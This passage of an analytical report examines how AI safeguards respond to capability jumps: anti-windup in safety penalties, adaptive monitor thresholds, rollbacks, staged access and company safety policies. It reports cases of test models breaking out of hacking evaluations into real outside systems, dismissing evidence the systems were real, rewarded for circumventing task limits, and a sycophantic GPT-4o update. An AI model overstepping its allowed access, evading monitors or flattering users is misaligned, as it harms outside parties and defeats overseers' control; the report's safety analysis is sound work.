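### Demand stored at the maximum

Many programs also cap the weight, and Hou and colleagues set their cap at 50. Suppose the weight has just reached 50, but a serious problem keeps the cost 20 above the limit for another 50 updates. Without protection, v keeps rising by 2 per update and reaches 150, while the weight stays at 50. The developers then fix the problem, and the cost drops to 10 below the limit. A weight of 10 would be enough to keep it there.

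The stored value now falls by 1 per update. The weight therefore stays at 50 for 100 updates after the danger has passed, then takes 40 more to fall to 10. If the program had capped v at 50, the weight would have reached 10 in 40 updates.

The direct effect is lost performance, since the system behaves more cautiously than it has to. This could also become a safety problem, because people who see a safeguard blocking harmless work long after the danger has gone have a reason to switch it off.

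*Online Feedback Optimization of Energy Storage to Smooth Data Center Grid Impacts* (2026) describes the same fault in a system that uses batteries to keep grid voltage within limits. Once the batteries are at full power, the penalty weights can keep growing without any effect on the voltage. The system then reacts sluggishly, or even swings back and forth, while the errors unwind. The remedy is to discard the latest change in the weights when the batteries are at their limit. As Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, physical limits like these hold regardless of the controller's commands. The design still has to allow for them.

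### Ways to prevent windup

The table shows how many updates the weight takes to reach 10 under each of four common remedies in both examples, rising after the quiet period or falling after the emergency.

| Method | What the program does with v | Going up | Coming down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always adds K times the error | 30 | 140 |
| Clamping | Adds K times the error, then cuts off v at 0 and 50 | 5 | 40 |
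| Conditional integration | Skips the update if it would push the output further outside its range | 5 | 40 |
| Resetting | Sets v to 0 whenever the cost is below the limit | 5 | 1, but the weight drops to 0 |
| Back-calculation | Adds K times the error, plus a tenth of the gap between λ and v | 9 | 51 |

Clamping is the simplest remedy for windup and needs no tuning. But it limits only the sum of past errors, and a PID controller's output includes other terms too. If the sum contributes 40 and the proportional term 30, the output is already well over a cap of 50, but the sum is still below its own limit and keeps growing.

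Conditional integration checks the whole output. Engineers often call this clamping too. Synapticon's motor controller manual, *Anti-Windup Control*, uses the term for a version that subtracts the latest addition whenever the sum passes its limit.

The drawback of conditional integration is that it freezes the sum at whatever value it has reached. Suppose the sum contributes 5, and a cost well below the limit makes the proportional term −8. The output is −3, so the weight is zero, and the sum's contribution stays at 5 for as long as the cost remains that low. The penalty then starts higher when the next problem arises, which helps if that problem resembles the last one but may make the penalty too strong if it doesn't.

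Centorrino and colleagues drain the stored value instead. They calculate the weight and the change in the stored value ξ as

μ = max(0, ξ + k_p·g)

dξ/dt = k_i(μ − ξ)

where μ is the weight, g is the cost minus the limit, and k_p and k_i set the strength of the proportional and integral action. While the weight is above zero, the second line works out to k_i·k_p·g, so ξ adds up violations as usual. When the weight is zero, ξ shrinks by a fixed percentage per unit of time. A brief dip below the limit therefore erases little, and a long quiet period leaves neither credit nor an old penalty behind. They prove that ξ never becomes negative if it doesn't start negative. Their proofs that the whole method finds the right solution mostly require convex problems, which training a neural network is not.

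#### Resetting the penalty to zero

Dual restarts reset the penalty's weight as soon as the system meets its limit, which prevents the penalty from staying too strong. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, explain why this method often fails. The program has to know exactly whether the system is within the limit, but measurements are noisy and computers round numbers. The system may also fall below the limit only briefly.

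Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that a weight of 10 is holding the cost at the limit. One noisy reading slightly below the limit resets the weight to zero, and it takes another 100 units of excess to bring it back to 10, as much as the original jump caused with a clamp. If the cost stays around the limit and the noise is symmetrical, about half of all readings will fall below the limit. For a safety penalty, resetting looks like the worst of the four methods, because it can remove a penalty that is working.

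Sohrabi and colleagues also address the ordinary overshoot of integral action, which clamping can't prevent because it happens even when the weight never reaches its cap. Their remedy is a proportional term based on a moving average of the errors:

λ_new = λ + κ_i·e + κ_p(ξ_now − ξ_before)

Here e is the latest error, ξ is its moving average, and κ_i and κ_p set the strength of the two terms. The weight starts to fall once the average error drops quickly enough, even while the system is still over the limit.

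They compared this rule with the usual update, dual restarts and several popular optimizers on a standard classification problem whose most important constraints sit exactly at their limits. Only the new rule settled on the correct weights, even though they used the best settings a search found for each method. When they trained an image-recognition network to use fewer of its connections, the usual update overshot the target, but the new rule didn't.

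#### Back-calculation

Back-calculation feeds the difference between the actual weight and the stored value back into the sum:

v_new = v + K(C − d) + ρ(λ − v)

When v is within the allowed range, λ equals v and the last term is zero. If v is negative, the term pulls it back up. With ρ at 0.1, a quiet period can push v no lower than about −10, where the upward pull of 1 per update cancels the error. With ρ at 0.01, v falls to about −40 in the example and the penalty takes 23 updates to reach 10, which is only a little better than no protection.

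Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, also found slower recovery with smaller values of ρ. But ρ can also be too large: in the quiet-period example, any value above 2 would push v past zero and penalize a system that was well within its limit. The documentation for the simulation program 20-sim also warns that correcting too quickly makes the controller perform worse. According to a summary by IEEE, a professional organization for engineers, back-calculation generally gives a smoother recovery than clamping, which is simpler to implement.

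Anti-windup correction and clamping are closely related. In *Anti-Windup Approximations of Oblique Projected Dynamics for Feedback-Based Optimization*, Hauswirth, Dörfler and Teel (2020) studied integral controllers that work continuously instead of in separate updates. They proved that the controller's behavior approaches projection as the anti-windup correction gets stronger. Projection cancels any part of a movement that would leave the allowed range, which is what a clamp at zero does to a penalty weight. A computer program can clamp a number directly, so there is little reason to use an approximation there.

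Back-calculation is more useful when nobody knows exactly where the limit is, because it needs only the difference between what the controller ordered and what happened. A company might order its staff to investigate every alert without knowing how many they have time for. The number they actually investigate would reveal the limit.

Lawrence and colleagues let a learning program choose ρ along with the controller's other settings. The program could improve ρ only in runs where the controller reached a limit, since the correction is zero in all the others. Similarly, a test can't show whether a safeguard has working protection against windup unless the safeguard reaches its lowest or highest setting during the test.

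### How much difference anti-windup makes

In *A Control Theoretical Approach to Online Constrained Optimization*, Casti, Bastianello and colleagues (2023) studied problems whose objectives and constraints keep changing. They treated the requirement that a Lagrange multiplier can't be negative as a form of saturation and handled it with back-calculation. Because their algorithm contains a model of how the problem changes, such as a wave of known frequency, it can converge on the moving solution, while a standard method always lags behind.

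In their simulation, the limits regularly switched between affecting the solution and not affecting it. After each switch, the algorithm needed time to find the solution again. Without anti-windup, these transients lasted much longer and the errors were larger. But the transients also occurred with anti-windup, and Casti and colleagues can't guarantee exact tracking while the limits keep switching.

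The standard method in this comparison cuts off its weights at zero inside the update, so it had no stored-up error to unwind. However, it never got as close to the solution as the other two did between switches. The more elaborate controller is more accurate because it stores more about the past, but it therefore also has more to unwind.

A follow-up, Casti and Zampieri's *Anti-windup design for internal model online constrained optimization* (2025), calculates ρ from known bounds on the problem. This reduced the errors further, especially at the switches, although the lower limit of zero applied to the solution and not to penalty weights. In one test, the problem followed a triangular wave, which rises in a straight line, turns abruptly and falls. The algorithm's model assumed a straight line, so the corners contributed to errors that the researchers call unavoidable. A break in the trend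 of AI capability would probably contribute to similar errors in a safety scheme built around the old trend.

Safety training also provides some evidence. Hou and colleagues use conditional integration at both ends of the range and clip the stored sum when the error changes direction. They trained robots on three tasks with and without this anti-windup protection, five times each. On a button-pressing task, the highest cost in 20 test episodes averaged 0.414 with anti-windup and 0.668 without it. On the other two tasks, it rose from 0.515 to 0.554 and from 0.007 to 0.008. The results varied so much between runs that Hou and colleagues don't claim statistical significance.

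Their controller may also be unusually prone to windup. At every update, it adds the sum of past errors to the previous weight, so it counts old errors repeatedly, whereas the usual update counts each error once. Removing windup protection might matter less in a controller that stores its sum separately.

Developers can also avoid keeping a long running sum. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the weight by solving a small problem built from the latest batch of data and the current policy's cost. This should leave much less stored-up error to unwind, though the weight still depends on costs already measured.

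### What anti-windup can't do

Anti-windup removes the delay that the controller itself causes. It doesn't otherwise make the safeguard faster or stronger, and it doesn't predict jumps. In the quiet-period example, the clamp saves 25 of the 30 updates, but the other 5 depend on K, which the clamp doesn't change. If the new skill required a weight of 60 and the cap was 50, the penalty would never be enough, with or without a clamp.

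*Integrator Anti-windup*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, illustrates this with an electric motor limited to 3 volts. Anti-windup stops the motor from overshooting its target speed but doesn't help it reach that speed sooner, because the voltage limit is physical. Avoiding the overshoot still saves time, and with a problem that grows by itself, that time could determine whether a correction comes soon enough.

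A clamp at zero also leaves the system with no penalty when the jump comes. In the method of Hou and colleagues, a weight of zero means the policy trains for reward alone, and they suggest adding a separate constraint that stays active in that state. Setting the lower limit above zero is simpler. With a minimum weight of 4, the penalty in the example would reach 10 in 3 updates instead of 5. The policy then loses some reward during every quiet period, including the many that don't end in a jump.

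Anti-windup can also discard useful information. In the emergency example, the unprotected sum climbs to 150, which reflects how badly and for how long the strongest available penalty has failed. The clamped sum stays at 50. A developer would do well to record the discarded amount separately and treat a growing total as a reason to stop the run or add another safeguard.

### Can institutions wind up?

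None of these studies looked at companies or regulators, so extending their results to institutions is reasoning by analogy. The analogy seems to work best for clean records. Suppose a regulator tightens its oversight of a developer when incidents average one a month. The developer goes 20 months without an incident, then releases a model that causes three a month. If the regulator averages over the whole record, it will tighten oversight after 10 more months and 30 incidents. If it averages over only the last six months, it will do so after 2 months and 6 incidents.

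The long average in this example acts like an integral controller, though nobody set out to build one. After 40 clean months, the delay would be 20 months. The six-month window limits the credit much as a clamp would.

Emergency rules that outlast their cause resemble windup at the maximum. Once a government has imposed a total ban on an activity, further incidents can't make the ban stricter, but they can still increase public fear and the amount of evidence officials will demand before lifting it. Rules also persist for reasons unrelated to stored-up error. Repeal takes legislative time, some people may benefit from keeping the rule, and keeping it can be sensible if the danger might return.

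Comparing emergencies of different length and severity might help tell these explanations apart. If windup is the cause, a ban should outlast the danger by more after a long or severe emergency, even if the ban was total from the first day, whereas a slow repeal procedure should cause about the same delay in every case. Without such a comparison, a rule that outlasts its emergency is weak evidence of windup.

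Like the controllers described above, institutions have a memory of past results and limits on how far they can loosen or tighten, but they don't follow a fixed equation. A regulator can respond to one shocking incident by disregarding years of good behavior, which a running sum can't do. OpenAI's behavior before and after the July break-in doesn't look like windup. The company says it had underestimated the model, which is different from trusting a good record, and it lifted its training pause after two weeks.

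A developer's clean record is also more informative than the credit in the training example, which came entirely from before the system learned its new skill and so was no evidence of what the skill would do. When a company builds a new model, its record is still evidence of how careful and honest it is, though much weaker evidence of what the new model can do. A regulator could reasonably let a good record increase its trust in a company's reports without letting it delay the response to a more capable model.

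The biggest difference may be that people can plan around the rule. A developer that knows its whole record counts could delay a risky release until it has built up enough credit, or stop reporting small incidents. Shortening the memory only partly solves this, because a developer then has to behave well for only six months. A shorter memory also gives developers less reason to build a long record of good behavior.

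## Adjusting monitors and access after release

After releasing a model, a developer can still change how sensitive a monitor is and who may use which functions. Suppose a monitor scores every request for suspicion and blocks any request that scores above a threshold. A simple reactive rule lowers the threshold after each attack that gets through and raises it slightly after each attack the monitor stops.

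### An alarm level that moves after each error

Statisticians have studied this kind of rule for forecasts. Conformal inference puts a range around a forecast, wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It sets the width from past errors, so it can fail when new cases stop resembling old ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dealt with this by correcting the setting after every case:

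a_new = a_old + g(target − err)

Here err is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and g is the step size. For the monitor, a is the share of known past attacks that the current alarm level would let through. When a is zero or below, the monitor blocks everything. With a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.009 and each catch raises it by 0.001, so nine catches cancel one miss.

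Gibbs and Candès proved that after T rounds the actual error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(a, 1 − a) + g) / (Tg)

where a is the starting value. With a = 0.1, g = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.091, so the rule guarantees only that the miss rate will be no higher than 19.1%. After 10,000 rounds the guarantee tightens to about 11%.

The proof needs no assumptions about the attackers. A monitor misses no attacks if it blocks everything and catches none if it blocks nothing, so *a* always stays between −*g* and 1 + *g*. The rule is a form of integral action, so the bounds on *a* also bound the sum of past errors. But the guarantee holds only if the monitor can block every request, which few companies would allow for long.

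The long-run average miss rate is a poor measure of what happens just after a jump. Suppose a new model enables attacks that look less suspicious than any in the record. The monitor misses all of them until *a* falls to zero, which takes 12 misses in a row. Over 1,000 rounds, those misses raise the average miss rate by only about one percentage point. If each miss is a break-in, the company has had 12 break-ins while staying close to its target.

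| Step size | Misses in a row after the jump | Bound on the gap after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 112 | 0.901 |
| 0.005 | 23 | 0.181 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.019 |

A large step makes the monitor erratic, even though it looks best in this table. At 0.05, a single ordinary miss nearly halves a, and the monitor then blocks many more harmless requests. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. Their analysis suggests making the step proportional to the square root of how far the ideal setting shifts, so a shift four times as large needs a step twice as large, but nobody knows the size of a jump in advance.

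The rule can also wind up during a run of easy catches. If an attacker first sends 500 crude attacks and the monitor catches them all, *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The monitor will then miss 67 subtle attacks in a row before it blocks everything, yet the miss rate over all 567 rounds will be only 11.8%. Capping *a* at 0.1 would bring the number of missed attacks back to 12.

When Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on share prices, it stayed close to its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed setting failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. But they averaged the results over 500 trading days, so ten misses in a row would change the average by only two points. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), presents a method that has guarantees for shorter periods and adapts to shifts of changing size.

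### Adding a forecast

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) added a forecast to this kind of rule. A second model predicts the size of the next error, and the program widens the range in advance. The long-run guarantee holds even if these predictions are poor, because the running sum of errors eventually outweighs them.

Researchers tested the method on official US forecasts of COVID-19 deaths four weeks ahead. In California, during the winter wave of 2020–21, the official 80% ranges missed the true number in 8 of 10 weeks, while the new method's ranges missed it in 3. The method's second model was trained on forecast errors from other states, where deaths were rising at about the same time. AI developers could similarly learn from each other's incidents, though the first company to meet a new problem would not have this help.

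Forecasting made some other results worse. The second model only added noise where the errors had no pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues also noticed that a sum over all past errors can keep the long-run average near its target while the recent error rate swings widely. They suggest summing over a recent window instead.

*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) builds on this method. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied ordinary conformal inference to language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their program removes claims that fall below a certainty cutoff, which is set so that the rest of the answer is correct with a chosen probability. The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble those used to set the cutoff, which may no longer be true after a jump in capability.

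A further problem with attack monitors is that the rule needs data on their misses. A forecaster eventually learns how many people died, but a company may never learn that an attack succeeded. If half of all misses go unnoticed and the program counts them as catches, the real miss rate will settle at 20% while the records show 10%. A company can plant test attacks whose outcome it knows, but these only measure how well the monitor catches attacks that somebody has thought of.

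### Staged access, limits, rollback and withdrawal

Restricting access can work even when the monitor can't detect the danger. The table compares four ways to restrict access to a model that runs on the company's own servers.

| Control | Speed | Reversibility | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Works from the first day; each wider stage may take weeks | The company can stop widening access but can't undo what early users did | Most people have to wait, including many defenders |
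| Usage limits | Minutes to days | Easy to loosen | Interruptions to legitimate work |
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day in the case below | Easy if the earlier version still runs | Loss of the update's improvements |
| Withdrawal | Hours to days | The model can return, but some customers may not | Everyone loses the model at once |

Of the four measures, only staged access limits the damage before anyone notices a problem. The other three are mostly reactive. Withdrawal is the bluntest, and companies rarely choose it, although the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

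### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Although this was a change in behavior rather than a jump in ability, it shows how fast a company can correct a model it hosts.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy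 in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, as one would expect with a model that flatters people. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. So the trial partly measured user approval, the same thing that had caused the problem, and the update would probably have passed a longer trial with the same measure too.

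Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on its quantitative results. It has since added such a test and says it will block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when the measurements look good.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview before any outside violation. On April 7, 2026, it announced that only selected organizations would get the model, through Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), members could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products. Members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco and, according to the website mythos.one, more than 40 organizations beyond the launch partners.

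Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers to give the software industry time to prepare. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) found this reason convincing. The model had already discovered thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic never intended to release this model to everyone. Its eventual goal, according to a statement quoted by WaveSpeed, was to let users safely deploy models of the same class. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, it released two versions of such a model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, passes high-risk requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Claude Mythos 5 lifts some of those safeguards for trusted partners.

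This order of events helped mainly because the time spent building safeguards didn't add to the response delay. With a normal release, the public could have used the model's full hacking ability during those nine weeks.

It's less clear that nine weeks was enough for the defenders. In early November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand the month before (reported in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Newer models may have found some of these flaws, but a large backlog seems to have remained. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

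### Models that left their tests

Limits on customers' access do not protect against risks from a company's own tests. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got into real outside systems during hacking exercises, which developers usually run with many safeguards switched off.

The table gives dates for most of these cases and for one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose agents targeted real people and organizations.

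| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | July 9–13 | By mid-July, after an alert on June 27 about earlier activity | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April onward | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September |
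| Google, three incidents | May | Late July, when the testing partner notified developers | September 18 |
| AISI, tests of two companies' models | July 25–28 | July 28 | August 4 |

The dates of the breach come from Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents go online without permission about a month before the June alert, and that when the alert came, on-call staff decided the test could continue. Tom's Hardware notes that Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI named its models as the source.

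Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its hacking tests that day and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, and almost all of the three-month delay in finding it came before anyone looked. Two of the organizations whose systems Claude had entered hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

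The first search missed some records. Anthropic found the January incident in August while preparing files for an outside review by METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Many of these incidents happened because internet access was open when it should have been closed. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the evaluation company Irregular ran the Google test and that the same security issues had led to incidents with other developers' models. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes Meta's case, which the company disclosed on August 5, to a configuration error. OpenAI's models, by contrast, broke through a barrier that was in place.

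#### What the investigations found

In its first report, Anthropic described the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. By September, it also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real and their willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Its tests before release hadn't warned of problems this severe. Anthropic says it gave its first explanation too soon because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Stopping the tests on the first day was the right response under either explanation, which is a good argument for crude restrictions that can be applied before the cause is known.

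Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents. The new monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. A slower monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterward missed the most worrying case, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. Lowering the alarm threshold may not help much when a monitor misclassifies the situation in this way.

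In a simulated version of that case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI's investigation also pointed to training. Axios reports that some agents had received rewards after getting around the intended limits of their tasks, which may have reinforced that behavior.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a faster response, in which staff stopped every run within an hour of an alert. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. By the time staff stopped the runs, the activity had been going on for up to three days, because the alert came from general network security and nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on the vigilance of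 people outside the institute.

### Why open weights can't be recalled

All of these corrections relied on someone controlling the machines that ran the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can copy the file and run it elsewhere. The developer can remove its own download page, but it can't recall or update the copies, and users can often train the safeguards away. The developer also gets no logs from those copies, so it can't measure how they are used.

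Any staging therefore has to happen before the weights are published. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers for some months, then publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. The developer would still need a wider safety margin than for a hosted model, because better tools can make the published version more dangerous later.

The NCSC had warned in an earlier assessment that capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defense (NCSC). On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap, capable open models or with access bought from illegal resellers, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The weaknesses they exploited were not new, but AI made the attacks faster,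 cheaper and more persistent.

As the illegal resellers show, a company that hosts a model can't always control who uses it. But the company can close a resold account once it finds one, while no one can cut off access to a downloaded model. The NCSC's findings also don't show how much of the rise would have happened without open models.

Open weights help defenders too. OpenAI (2026) notes that Hugging Face used open models to reconstruct the July attack. Defenders and attackers who have a copy of a model can both use it without another company's permission.

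The NCSC's statements also suggest how late evidence of a rise in attacks can arrive. On September 22, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of patches had yet appeared, and he reported much the same on November 3. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. The statements may not measure quite the same thing, but a government waiting for a visible increase would have lost about two months. In December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

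### Signs that a release scheme is too slow

A rollout that finishes before useful evidence is available is the easiest warning sign to check for in advance. GPT-4o's update reached everyone in about a day, but the problem took another two days to become clear. Each stage of a rollout should last long enough to reveal the failures it is meant to catch, which can take weeks if they are rare.

A company should also record both when each incident happened and when staff found it. If the delay is typically longer than the time between releases, the company is usually correcting for a previous model. Anthropic found its January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, only after Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had also caused incidents.

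A growing queue of alerts is another bad sign. If monitors produce 120 alerts a day and staff can review 100, after a month 600 are waiting and each new one waits six days. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem in the company's checks on training tasks in the spring, when flawed tasks appeared faster than people could fix them. Some reviewers also dismissed real problems as false alarms. A shrinking queue is therefore reassuring only if a second reviewer rechecks a sample of the dismissed alerts.

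If most reports of violations come from victims, journalists or a general security alarm, the company's own monitors are probably checking for the wrong things, and a stricter alarm level won't fix that.

Permissions granted for earlier models also need to be reconsidered. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as abilities grew. A developer can keep a list of such exceptions, note which model each was approved for, and require a new decision before a more capable model runs under the same terms.

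## Setting thresholds and margins in company safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability thresholds in a written safety policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains in force while the company rewrites it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

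### Choosing the abilities and setting the thresholds

All three companies track whether their models can help with biological and chemical weapons or automate AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for hacking. Anthropic's current policy has none, although the company held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill. A threshold can only detect a jump in an ability that someone thought to list, so a policy also needs people who are free to act when no threshold exists.

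Anthropic defines its weapons thresholds by what a model would let people do. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team working on a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred or so leading specialists. Nobody can directly test whether a model crosses these thresholds, so companies use substitutes, such as expert quizzes and planning tasks, and argue from the results.

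The thresholds for AI research look more exact. Anthropic's policy sets one at double the fastest pace of progress the company sustained, over at least three model generations, without much help from AI. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the speedup. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would cross the threshold too.

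OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is much higher. It requires either an AI research scientist better than any human or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. After four months at that pace, a company would have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace, so the second test would confirm an acceleration very late.

In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not apply if AI did much of the research but overall progress stayed steady or slowed, reasoning that a steady trend may well continue. Google DeepMind reported a similar situation in October, with much automation but no significant acceleration. But if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and that slowdown ends, the pace could rise abruptly with no warning from the threshold.

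### Placing a warning level

Preparations take time, so they have to start below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before models reach its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. In an April 2026 addition to the same page, the company introduced lower Tracked Capability Levels for some dangers. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, reaching one of these lower levels triggers a proportionate assessment and matching safeguards.

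OpenAI's framework has two levels for each ability, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes the company for dropping the Low and Medium levels of its 2023 version, arguing that it should track risks long before they become problems. The High level did give early warning in hacking, where OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, six months before it suspected that Astra was Critical.

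A company can also use general capability as the trigger. Since August, OpenAI has required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule is easy to apply because the company doesn't have to measure the particular danger first, but it also leads the company to monitor models that may not pose that danger.

Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research that would trigger lighter versions of the same safeguards. The company did something similar in 2024 with autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. It concluded that this ability, at the level the company first set, didn't yet require the stronger safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests and faster preparation.

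None of the three policies calculates the margin between warning and danger from the growth rate, the response delay and the size of a possible jump. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version came fairly close by defining an alert threshold as the point at which a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. That accounts for growth between tests, but not for the time a company needs to respond after a test triggers the alert.

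### How Anthropic's test interval and margin changed

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 set an explicit margin. The company would design its tests to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

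In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Instead, staff would informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities.

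The effect of the longer interval depends on how fast capability grows. The next table shows how long the old buffer would last at the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example and at the doubled pace that defines its acceleration threshold.

| Growth in effective compute | Sixfold buffer lasts | Left after three months without a test | Left after six months without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
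| 9-fold a year | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 81-fold a year | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | None |

The rest of the buffer has to cover both the time needed to respond and any jump in capability. At the normal pace, a jump worth seven months of progress, like Mythos Preview's in exploiting software flaws, would use up all of that remainder even with tests every three months. At the doubled pace, six months without a test would exhaust the whole buffer even without a jump. The fourfold rule would have required a test after about 3.8 months, leaving only about a month to respond.

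Anthropic's reason for testing less often is still good. At the usual growth rate, three more months between tests reduce the margin by about 3.5 points on the Epoch index, while the uncertainty in a single score can reach eight points. If the extra time makes the tests much more accurate, that gain outweighs the lost margin. The case for abandoning the buffer is weaker. Not knowing the right size is a reason to choose a generous buffer and revise it, and outsiders cannot check an informal estimate.

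Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its main assessments are now Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and which describe its models as they were no more than 30 days earlier. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than before, it has 30 days to publish one. These extra analyses are the policy's main protection against a jump in capability between reports, but the 30-day limit doesn't cover the time Anthropic takes to notice the jump.

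The other two companies also started with numerical testing intervals. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, called for them at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's framework now calls for full evaluations when the company has a new frontier model or significantly changes how it deploys one. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind said only that it would test its most powerful models regularly.

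### Preparing safeguards and naming who decides

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The 2025 version didn't specify adequate safeguards for a Critical model and called for a halt to further development until the company had done so. OpenAI was therefore still defining its security requirements after Astra had caused alarm. It kept its largest reinforcement learning run, which it says is for future versions of Astra, on hold until the new requirements were in place on August 28. In the delay budget, OpenAI's building stage came after detection.

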